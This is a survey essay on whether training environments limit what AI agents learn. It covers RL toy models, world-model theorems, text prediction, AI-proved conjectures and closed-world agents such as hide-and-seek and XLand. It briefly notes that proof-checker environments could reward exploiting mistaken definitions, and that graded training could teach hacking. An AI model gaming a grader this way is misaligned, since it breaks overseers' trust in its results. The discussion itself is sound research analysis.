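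Adding environments speeds up the spread of a general strategy when practice in one carries over to others. Suppose there are 100 similar environments, and using the general strategy more often in one raises its use in each of the others by half as much. If these effects simply add together, the strategy spreads 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times as fast as it would in one environment. Local skills that don't carry over improve no faster than before. A general strategy that would have lost out to local skills in any single environment can therefore overtake them when the model trains on all 100.

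*Physics of RL* calls the smallest number of environments at which this happens the critical diversity. The rarer the strategy is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. In the simplest case, halving the strategy's initial share of attempts halves its early growth, and roughly doubling the number of environments makes up for it. The post also reports the same pattern in simulations where environments differed from one another and skills transferred better between similar ones.

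### What the toy model takes for granted

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. In the simulations, the general strategy has an advantage in skill on average and carries over between environments at least as well as local skills do, so we would expect variety to help. It is unclear how often real training meets these conditions. A commenter on the post suggests that goals tied to a particular context might often make the best tactics easier to notice and learn, which would favour local skills.

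The model also makes several simplifications:

- Every attempt is either fully general or fully local.
- Getting better at local skills does nothing for the general strategy.
- Both kinds of skill can eventually earn a perfect score.
- The system trains on all environments at once, and training continues until nothing changes.
- Neither kind of skill costs anything to use or maintain.

*Physics of RL* describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, but not all of them favor the general strategy. A system that reasons about what a grader wants can also use local tricks, and allowing for this would make it easier for the general strategy to win. Accounting for the resources each skill requires could help or hurt the general strategy. One commenter points out that a single general skill may require fewer resources than hundreds of local ones, but if it works only by drawing on local skills,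 the system needs resources for both.

In the example, running 100 environments in parallel also means 100 times as much training, so the apparent benefit of variety might come from the extra training. But variety would still help in this example if the total amount of training stayed the same. If 100 environments split the training that one had before, each local skill would get a hundredth of the practice, while the general strategy would get about half as much reinforcement as before. Its advantage over local skills would still be a factor of 50.5.

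Measurements from real training would be a better guide than such calculations. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures on traits during RL, is a step towards them. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors tested it on several RL pipelines and models. They intend the measurements as common ground for comparing and testing qualitative arguments about why traits spread.

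### Evidence from training runs

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar growth law in the training of a language model. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to

π × Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and Ā is how far their average reward lies above that of their group, in standardised units. The developers compared the reward gains they had predicted before RL with the gains that followed, across 318 training runs. A behaviour's initial frequency was informative, but they could predict its later course more accurately by also taking into account how much the reward favoured it. Some behaviours became much more or much less common during RL.

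Under this law too, a behaviour that never appears in any attempt does not become more common, so variety can help a strategy spread only after some attempt has used it. The behaviours in the Beam study concerned safety and alignment and were mostly inclinations rather than skills, so the comparison does not test whether variety favours general skills.

*LegoEnv* (2026) comes closer to such a test, but its results give the general-skills view little support. The researchers built task environments for AI agents by recombining modules and used 1,516 of them to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. By step 40, its success rate on outside tests had risen from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, and it stayed in that range. Every saved version of the model did better than the original, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Meanwhile, the reward on the training environments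 kept rising. The model had apparently learned what would transfer to other tasks and then went on fitting the particular environments.

A large collection of environments can still fail to teach a skill. These environments number over a thousand, but every request in them called for at least one change to stored data, so training never rewarded a model for declining a request. After supervised training, two weaker models scored five to eight points lower on a test of whether a model recognises that none of its tools fits the request.

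This is weak evidence against the toy model. Qwen3.8-27B had learned many general skills before RL began, so there may have been little left to gain. The environments, though numerous, may also be similar because they were made from the same modules. Agents trained from scratch in varied simulated worlds give a cleaner test.

### What an agent must know about its world

An environment can also require generality by setting many different goals in a single world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve enough of these goals must have learned how its world works.

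The setting is a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses from at least two actions, and the world moves to a new state with some fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state, can eventually get from any state to any other, and behaves without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one room and then pressing a button in another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

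The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so with δ = 0.1 it achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90% as often as the best agent would. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

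√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of one half, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51. At a depth of 501, the limit falls to about 0.03. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, the error at that depth is at most 0.1. So an agent that has even modest success at long tasks of every kind must encode a fairly accurate model of its world.

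The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must choose between two goals, opening the door on at most 30 pulls or opening it on more than 30. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If it picks "more than 30" but switches to "at most 40" when the threshold rises to 40, the true probability is probably between 0.3 and 0.4. Richens and colleagues show that a series of such choices recovers every transition probability, within the error given above.

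The result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, even if it is optimal. The agent only has to know which action is best, and the same action can be best under many different probabilities.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let it handle deeper goals. At every depth it failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as the goals got deeper, at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment.

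### New goals in the same world

A model of how the world works can in principle serve any goal in that world. Richens and colleagues note that their proof only needs the agent to succeed at a small set of simple goals, rather than every possible goal. Training on that set could therefore give an agent the knowledge to pursue goals that were never rewarded, and they suggest this as one way emergent capabilities could arise. For example, an agent that learned to keep a chemical plant running through long and varied schedules would encode a lot about how to damage it.

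That knowledge may not amount to a dangerous capability, for two reasons. First, the theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent can use it to plan. A person might have to extract the model and run a separate planning program on it. Second, the guarantee is weak for rare events. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error for an event with a probability of one in a thousand could be more than six times that probability. If explosions are that rare, an agent could run the plant very well without knowing what causes them.

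Richens and colleagues also apply the theorem to evolution. Some theories hold that human reasoning needed special conditions, such as complex social groups or unpredictable food supplies. The goals in the proof, however, are simple navigation choices for a single agent. An animal that had to get these right the first time, because a mistake could kill it, would need a world model good enough to support much more advanced reasoning. This only partly conflicts with Ngo's view that human intelligence depended on a long list of unusual features, because the theorem describes agents that already succeed and doesn't show that evolution or training will produce them. The hard paths hypothesis could therefore still be true.

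### Why the model does not carry over to another world

An agent needs more knowledge to succeed in a different world. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp and a buzzer together. An agent that knows this can achieve any goal that involves them, such as making a noise or lighting the room. But if someone removes the lamp, the agent can't tell whether the buzzer will still work unless it knows whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp, which it didn't need to know in the original world. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier proved that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned which things cause which. Richens and colleagues combine the two results to conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

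Removing a lamp is a small change compared with moving from chess to computer networks or viruses, which even a perfect model of chess doesn't cover. Richens and colleagues see their theorem as both an explanation of general skill and a limit on strong AI, because an agent can't generalise further than its ability to learn how the world works. They expect some of that learning to require direct interaction with the real world, which takes time however fast the agent thinks.

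## The case that human text has already raised the limit

Some researchers take a middle view. They accept that an environment limits what a learner can acquire, but think the internet records so much of human culture that the limit is high for a model trained on it.

### What GPT-3 changed

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a version of this argument in 2020, in the comments on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*. He described the evolution of language as a chicken-and-egg problem. Putting complex ideas into sounds helps only if listeners can recover the ideas, and listeners gain nothing from that ability until someone speaks. Similarly, the abilities needed to build a technological society may bring little benefit to anyone who doesn't already live in one. Byrnes suspected that this was why human intelligence took so long to evolve. A language model doesn't face this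 problem because the language and the society already exist. He thought GPT-3 had already learned a wide range of human-like concepts from text, and that its architecture, rather than its environment, kept it from becoming an AGI.

Ngo accepted the point about language but was less sure that GPT-3 could reason. He compared it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, which also did very well at its task without general intelligence, but he called the evidence from GPT-3 significantly weaker. He found it plausible that progress from training on language alone would level off before producing reasoning.

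Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, had expected AGI later than many of his colleagues did, and the hard paths hypothesis was one of his main reasons. After GPT-3 he gave more weight to the possibility that designing a suitable environment would not be too hard, and he moved his forecast earlier. He still doubted that predicting text would be enough with only small improvements to the learner, but he didn't rule out that larger models would learn to reason.

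Byrnes expected a better architecture to learn general reasoning from the same text. Ngo and Shah replied that if predicting text doesn't require reasoning, a better learner won't acquire it from that task either. So their disagreement depends on whether predicting text requires reasoning.

### What predicting text rewards

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of its examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but the model sees 8,633 first and has to predict the factors. A model that assigns equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of ln 21, or about 3.0, on the first factor, while a model that can factor the number has a loss near zero.

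Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A mathematician may spend months on a proof and discard most attempts, while a model has to predict each line from the text before it. A programmer who reports a bug has usually seen the program crash. If the report follows the code, a model predicts it better by spotting the flaw from the code alone. In an argument, each person only has to state their own view, but a good predictor has to work out what that person knows, which objection they will raise and where they will go wrong. Yudkowsky notes that predicting someone's mistakes is different from being prone to them, just as an actress can play a fool without being one.

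Finding flaws in code and anticipating how people respond to arguments are both potentially dangerous skills, and both help a model predict everyday text. The reward version of the claim therefore gives no reason to expect a text predictor to stop improving once it matches the skill of the people who wrote the text.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Some commenters objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. Perfect prediction is beyond any human, they argued, but so is perfect chess. Others replied that the argument needs only the weaker premise that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, and one of the critics accepted that premise.

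The reach version still sets limits. If the primes have hundreds of digits, factoring their product would lower the loss, but no efficient method for ordinary computers is publicly known, and a half-working method wouldn't lower it at all. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't manage it. Rare skills also get little reinforcement. If factoring helps with one token in a billion, reducing the loss on that token by 3.0 lowers the average loss by only three billionths. And some tokens, such as the score of a football match, depend on facts that the model can't work out from anything it has read.

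### Outplaying the players in the data

An early experiment by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (*Transcendence*, 2024) showed that a model trained to predict the games of weak chess players can play better than they do. A model that predicts such players well normally plays like them, because it reproduces their mistakes along with their good moves. The team took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small language models to predict their text. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers did not give the models the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board.

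The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable moves. At a temperature near zero, where a model nearly always plays its top choice, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed the top rating in its data.

To see why this works, suppose that three players are each perfect in one phase of the game and move at random in the other two. The phases are equally long, and every position offers ten moves. In the opening, the opening specialist always finds the best move and the other two find it one time in ten, so its average probability is

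(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4.

A model that picks moves with these average probabilities finds the best move 40% of the time, the same rate as each specialist over a whole game. Every other move has a probability of only about 0.07, so a model that always picks the most probable move plays perfectly in all three phases, in effect by taking a vote among the players that cancels out their individual errors.

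Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting a model that copies the average exactly can never beat the best player in its data, so the gain must come from the lower temperature. In the real games, most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions.

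Voting removes only the errors that differ from player to player. If most players make the same mistake, voting keeps it. This may be why the third model, whose training data had less varied moves, failed to improve. The researchers wrote that their results gave no evidence of a model finding solutions that human experts could not.

### Human data as a limit

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is itself the limit and that only an agent's own experience can lift it. David Silver helped create AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which Ngo cites. They accept that human text made models far more general than any agent trained in a simulator. But they think that in the switch to text, these systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves, as AlphaZero did when it found new strategies in chess and Go. New theorems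 and technologies lie outside existing human data, and by 2025 developers had used or would soon use most of the data that could still improve a strong model.

Silver and Sutton illustrate this by imagining agents trained on human reasoning from earlier periods. An agent trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Silver and Sutton expect an agent that can't do the same to become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

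The example understates what records can teach, because they may contain patterns that their authors didn't understand. Training a model to predict a long table of eclipse dates rewards it for finding the cycle behind them, even if the people who kept the table thought eclipses were omens. But no text from that time contained measurements of the light from heated hydrogen, which physicists later needed to develop quantum mechanics.

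Human scoring can add another limit. If an expert judges an idea before anyone has tried it, the model gets no reward for a good idea that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards, based on what happens after the agent acts, such as exam results for a tutoring system or the strength of a new material. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

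### An 80-year-old conjecture

In 2026, AI models produced mathematics that no human had written down. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 pairs. For large n, a carefully scaled grid gives about

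n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. As n grows, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, whose elements form lattices in many dimensions. It took the lattice points inside a bounded region and projected them onto the plane. If f measures the number of dimensions, there are at most A^f points and, up to a factor of two, at least B^f pairs at unit distance. Here A and B are constants, and B is larger than A. The exponent is then at least

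log B / log A,

which is above 1 and doesn't depend on f. Increasing f gives ever larger sets of points without losing the advantage.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the main ideas of the disproof to earlier work in number theory. The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow. Sawin explains that people would have missed it because the natural calculation for any one number system gives Erdős's own bound again, so nothing suggests that a more complicated system would help. Another of the mathematicians, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the dimension, but found the idea daunting.

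Voting among experts can't explain this result. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a model that repeated the most common opinion would have tried to prove it. The edited record of the actual model's reasoning shows that it spent most of its effort on counterexamples.

### How far beyond the text

Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who commented on the proof, suggests a way to measure how hard it was to find. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would let them reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly

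2^k + t,

because an expert without hints could try every possible series of k bits. Ten bits means about a thousand attempts, and forty bits about a trillion. "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, although Gowers would count it as more because it was so surprising. He guessed that the whole series was fairly short. His colleague Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one.

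On this measure, the model had gone only slightly beyond the text, and patience and wide reading could account for much of its success. Gowers was relieved that it had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he expected a proof to need a major new idea. But he also predicted that AI would soon solve problems whose solutions were harder to explain away.

In October, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called the construction "alien craziness". Because the central construction was new, the proof required more than combining known tools.

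Another result concerned matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes roughly n^ω steps, and researchers had tried since the 1960s to find the smallest possible ω. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many of his colleagues were extremely confident it was 2. In November, OpenAI's AI system proved that it is exactly 9/4, so the prevailing opinion in the field was wrong, as it had been about the unit distance conjecture.

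The minimum spanning tree problem asks for the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point. In August 2026, *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in an online list of open problems, still listed Bernard Chazelle's algorithm from 2000 as the fastest known method that doesn't use random choices. For n points and m possible links, it takes time proportional to m · α(m, n), where α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. Three months later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm whose time is proportional to m alone. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model Astra 6.2. The practical gain is small, but the question had been open for decades.

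These results show that a model trained on human text can do more than repeat or average what people have written. They don't show that predicting text is enough by itself, because reasoning models are usually also trained with RL, and researchers disagree about how much RL adds.

### What a proof checker can reward

No existing text contained these proofs, but a simple grader can check them. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translated the disproof of the unit distance conjecture into 14,831 lines of Lean, assuming only two earlier published results. An environment containing the conjecture, those two results and a proof checker would therefore have rewarded the disproof before anyone knew it existed.

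Neither the grader nor anyone else has to understand the proof. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. An expert who had to approve each idea in advance might have stopped such a proof early. The checker removes that limit, as Silver and Sutton hoped grounded rewards would.

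The content version still holds, because a theorem follows from axioms and definitions the model already has, so finding a proof takes computation but no new facts about the world. The reach version helps explain why human text still mattered. A checker that only accepts or rejects complete proofs gives a beginner nothing to learn from on a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Textbooks and papers supply the intermediate steps, and easier theorems give the model something it can already prove. People can also give direction. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

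Proof checkers also have a loophole. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. If a mistake in a definition makes a hard conjecture easy to prove, a training environment built on the checker will reward exploiting the mistake.

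Attacks on software resemble proofs, because a model can deduce a flaw from the code and check an attack by running it. A model trained on human text and with an automatic grader could therefore learn much more about hacking than people have written. But finding out how an untested chemical affects living cells may take a laboratory experiment.

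## What agents trained in closed worlds learned

A closed world is a simulated environment, such as a board game, that contains no human text or other outside data. An agent that starts untrained there can learn only from the world's rules, its scoring and the other agents in it. Closed worlds give the cleanest test of the claim because researchers don't have to work out which abilities came from elsewhere.

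### Superhuman play from the rules alone

AlphaZero's world consisted of the rules of a board game and a copy of itself to play against. The only reward was the result, z, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position, a neural network gives every legal move a probability pₐ and predicts the result, v. A search then uses these numbers to look ahead, spending a share qₐ of its effort on each move. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

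(z − v)² − Σ qₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing large. The first term improves the network's predictions of who will win. The second moves its probabilities towards the moves that looked best after the search. The next search then starts from better probabilities and finds better moves, which the network learns from in turn.

AlphaZero's training was enough for superhuman chess, shogi and Go. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, it won 155 games and lost 6. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and none could play the other two. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) notes that game-playing agents can often handle new maps and opponents but still play only the games they trained on. A chess network can't output a Go move,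 so a fairer test needs an agent whose controls would let it do many different things.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation. Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in a space with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each time step, hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. Agents also lost points for straying too far from the play area, but no points depended directly on how they used the boxes or ramps.

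At first, hiders ran away and seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, seekers learned to use a ramp to jump into the shelter. Hiders needed only 10 million more games to learn to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

The researchers expected the strategies to stop developing at that point. But after 380 million games in total, seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it could move the box too. Hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter. Some hiders also used boxes as shields while they ran out of the play area.

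Riding boxes is consistent with all three versions of the claim, since the rules as coded allowed it and it helped seekers score. It is more of a problem for predicting capabilities, because people can have a complete description of an environment and still be unable to tell what agents will learn in it. The researchers had built this small world and knew all its rules and rewards, yet they did not foresee the last two of the six stages.

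To see what carried over, Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks with the same objects and controls, and compared them with untrained agents and with agents that had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both at locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the untrained agents and ended up no better at it, even though they had built shelters in a vast number of games.

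Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse, and that the gains came from reusing the network's representations of objects. The rivalry had produced elaborate behaviour, but very little of it helped even with closely related tasks in the same simulation.

### What an opponent adds

The rules of hide-and-seek never changed, but every time one side improved, the other side's environment became harder. Seekers, for example, had no locked shelters to get into until hiders learned to build them.

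Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, also keeps the difficulty at a useful level. A beginner who plays a master almost never wins, so there are few wins for training to reinforce, while games against an equal produce both wins and losses. Because a copy of the agent always matches its current skill, nobody has to design a series of gradually stronger opponents. The agent can make a large advance through many small improvements, as humans did through culture.

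An opponent also gives exploration a direction. The novelty-seeking agents had no opponents and got a reward for reaching situations they had rarely been in. When Baker and colleagues defined a situation only by where the boxes were, these agents moved the boxes a lot. When the definition included everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes far less, presumably because they now had many easier ways to reach something new. The hide-and-seek agents didn't need to be told which details mattered.

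The rules still limit what self-play can produce. Two competent players of noughts and crosses draw every game, so they stop giving each other new problems. Chess takes far longer to exhaust, but no number of chess games would teach a player the rules of Go. By the information argument, a learner also can't get facts about the outside world from a copy of itself that doesn't have them. Baker and colleagues describe the range of strategies in their environment as "inherently bounded" and doubt that agents would get beyond the six stages unless someone changed the environment.

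Agents may also learn far less than the rules allow. Baker and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of short stretches of play used in each update of the network. Agents learned to defend against ramps when the batch size was 32,000 or more, but training failed at 16,000 and 8,000. Agents also went through fewer stages when the researchers randomised the world less.

### How many levels a general skill takes

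Randomising the world helps because an agent can't rely on remembering one layout. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels come from a generator program. The player has to get past obstacles and is rewarded only for reaching the coin at the end. The researchers trained agents on different numbers of levels for the same total amount of play, then tested them on new levels. They did the same with randomly generated mazes. The table shows the percentage of levels that agents solved.

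| Number of training levels | CoinRun: training levels | CoinRun: new levels | Mazes: training levels | Mazes: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

Agents trained on 100 CoinRun levels nearly mastered those levels but failed one new level in three, while agents trained on 16,000 failed about one in 45. In mazes, agents needed more training levels, and the gap between their scores on training mazes and new ones almost closed only at around 64,000. Even the lowest scores on new levels overstate the agents' skill, because some levels are easy. In a later version of CoinRun, an agent that can't see the screen still gets half the maximum reward.

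How general a skill an agent learns from the same environment also depends on its network design. The figures above come from the better of two designs. After training on 4,000 CoinRun levels, the smaller, simpler design solved only 78.4% of new levels, while the larger one solved 95.9%.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in a classic arcade game. In most games, these agents became competent at the first several levels but learned almost nothing that worked when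 the levels came in a random order.

In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved agents' scores on the training levels themselves. Memorisation alone would not easily explain this, since more levels would mean more to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the range of levels works as a curriculum, in which what agents learn on easy levels helps them with hard ones. For each of eight games, they also trained agents on a single hard level. After 200 million steps, the agents' average score was zero in all eight games, because random play almost never reached a reward.

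Training on varied levels can therefore help agents score at all when a single level would not. In the toy model of general strategies, by contrast, variety helped a strategy that agents were already using to outpace local tricks. The results support the reach version of the claim, but they also mean that a designer can sometimes remove this obstacle to scoring just by generating more levels.

All these tests measured how well a skill carried over within one game. Each agent trained on a single game, and researchers did not test whether, for example, an agent trained to solve mazes could play a platform game.

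### XLand

DeepMind's XLand generates both the games and the levels. Players move through three-dimensional landscapes of platforms and ramps, carrying cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a first-person view of the world and a description of its goal, and gets a reward of 1 for every time step in which the goal is met. Other players may share its goal or have goals that conflict with it.

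In XLand, landscapes of nine by nine tiles allow more than 10¹⁶ layouts, and Stooke and colleagues calculate more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The agent trained on about 700,000 games. These counts overstate the variety, because swapping a purple sphere for a yellow one counts as a new game, even though Stooke and colleagues assume that colour hardly affects difficulty. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, a new goal is also only a new task under the same rules, and XLand's physics stayed the same throughout.

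Stooke and colleagues tested the agent on 11,746 tasks kept out of training. It scored on 95% of them, including every task that a person could solve. This measure is lenient, because one rewarded time step out of 900 counted as scoring. On 42 handwritten tasks, the agent collected an average of 585 points, at least 65% of what a perfect player could get. Those tasks included hide-and-seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had played before.

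One test placed the target on a platform with no ramp leading up to it, which could never happen in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed partly on the platform, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. It may have been looking for a ramp, or it may just have been moving things around, as it tended to when it had no solution. Training had never required it to build a ramp but had rewarded it for moving objects and for climbing to reach things, and combining those skills was enough to solve the new problem.

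The agent failed other tests. When a chasm separated it from the target, it fell in and couldn't get out, since no training world had contained a place without an exit. It couldn't build several ramps in succession. It also failed to lead another player onto a particular floor, although that player was following it. To succeed, it would have had to learn by experiment how the other player responded.

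Steering another player's movements is the closest thing to a dangerous skill in these tests, and the agent learned to do it consistently after about 30 minutes of further training on that task. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent the same amount of extra training on each of a range of hand-written tasks, and its score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum. Agents that started from scratch reached 9%, and most of them never scored. A test at the end of training can therefore show that an agent lacks an ability without showing how easily someone could add it.

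The agent needed more than a variety of tasks to learn. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the training system selected tasks on which the agent already beat random play but could still improve. Early in training, the researchers also rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then undoing it, to encourage exploration. When they removed these features, agents in the same world learned nothing useful.

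### AdA and changing rules

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, faced rules that changed from task to task. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added reactions between objects to XLand. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might take their place. Sometimes the player can't see these rules and has to discover them by trying things out. The new version allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks.

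AdA gets several tries at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. Its network stays fixed during testing, but its memory carries over from one try to the next. Training therefore rewards it for using early tries to find out how things work. On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra tries improved its score in more than 80% of cases. On 30 hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players did. The human players complained of lag, so comparing rates of improvement is more reliable than comparing scores.

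AdA had learned a way of experimenting, which is a more general ability than any fixed solution. Bauer and colleagues also measured how this ability depended on the richness of the environment. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. Even when two pools had the same number of tasks, agents could gain less from a larger network if the tasks were simpler. So in this world, richness did limit how well agents performed, especially those with larger networks.

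AdA's failures also reflect what its training lacked. It couldn't solve one task that human players could, in which the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand. AdA could often use a demonstration by another agent, and human demonstrations helped it a great deal in some tasks, but they couldn't make up for what its training tasks had left out.

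These results seem to weaken Ngo's hard paths hypothesis, since two agents trained in a closed world learned to handle many unfamiliar problems. However, all those problems involved the same few shapes and the same controls, and the researchers did not test the agents in any other world. XLand also had competition between agents, one of the special features Ngo thought developers would need to build in, and both agents needed a system that kept choosing tasks of the right difficulty. The results fit the view that general skills are attainable but depend on careful design.

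### More environments for language models

By 2025, researchers were applying the same ideas to language models that use tools, browse websites and write programs. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work. Some of the systems it covers train one agent on a mixture of websites, simulated households, software tools and programming, which improves results on those kinds of tasks and on others. But each additional environment tends to help less than the one before. Variety also makes training harder, because no single training method works well in every environment.

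Zhang and colleagues argue that only new sets of rules can prepare an agent for a world whose rules differ. More attempts or more tasks under the same rules, in their view, mainly make it better in the world it already knows. They turn their test of whether an agent could tell two environments E and E′ apart into a distance,

d(E, E′) = sup D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) ),

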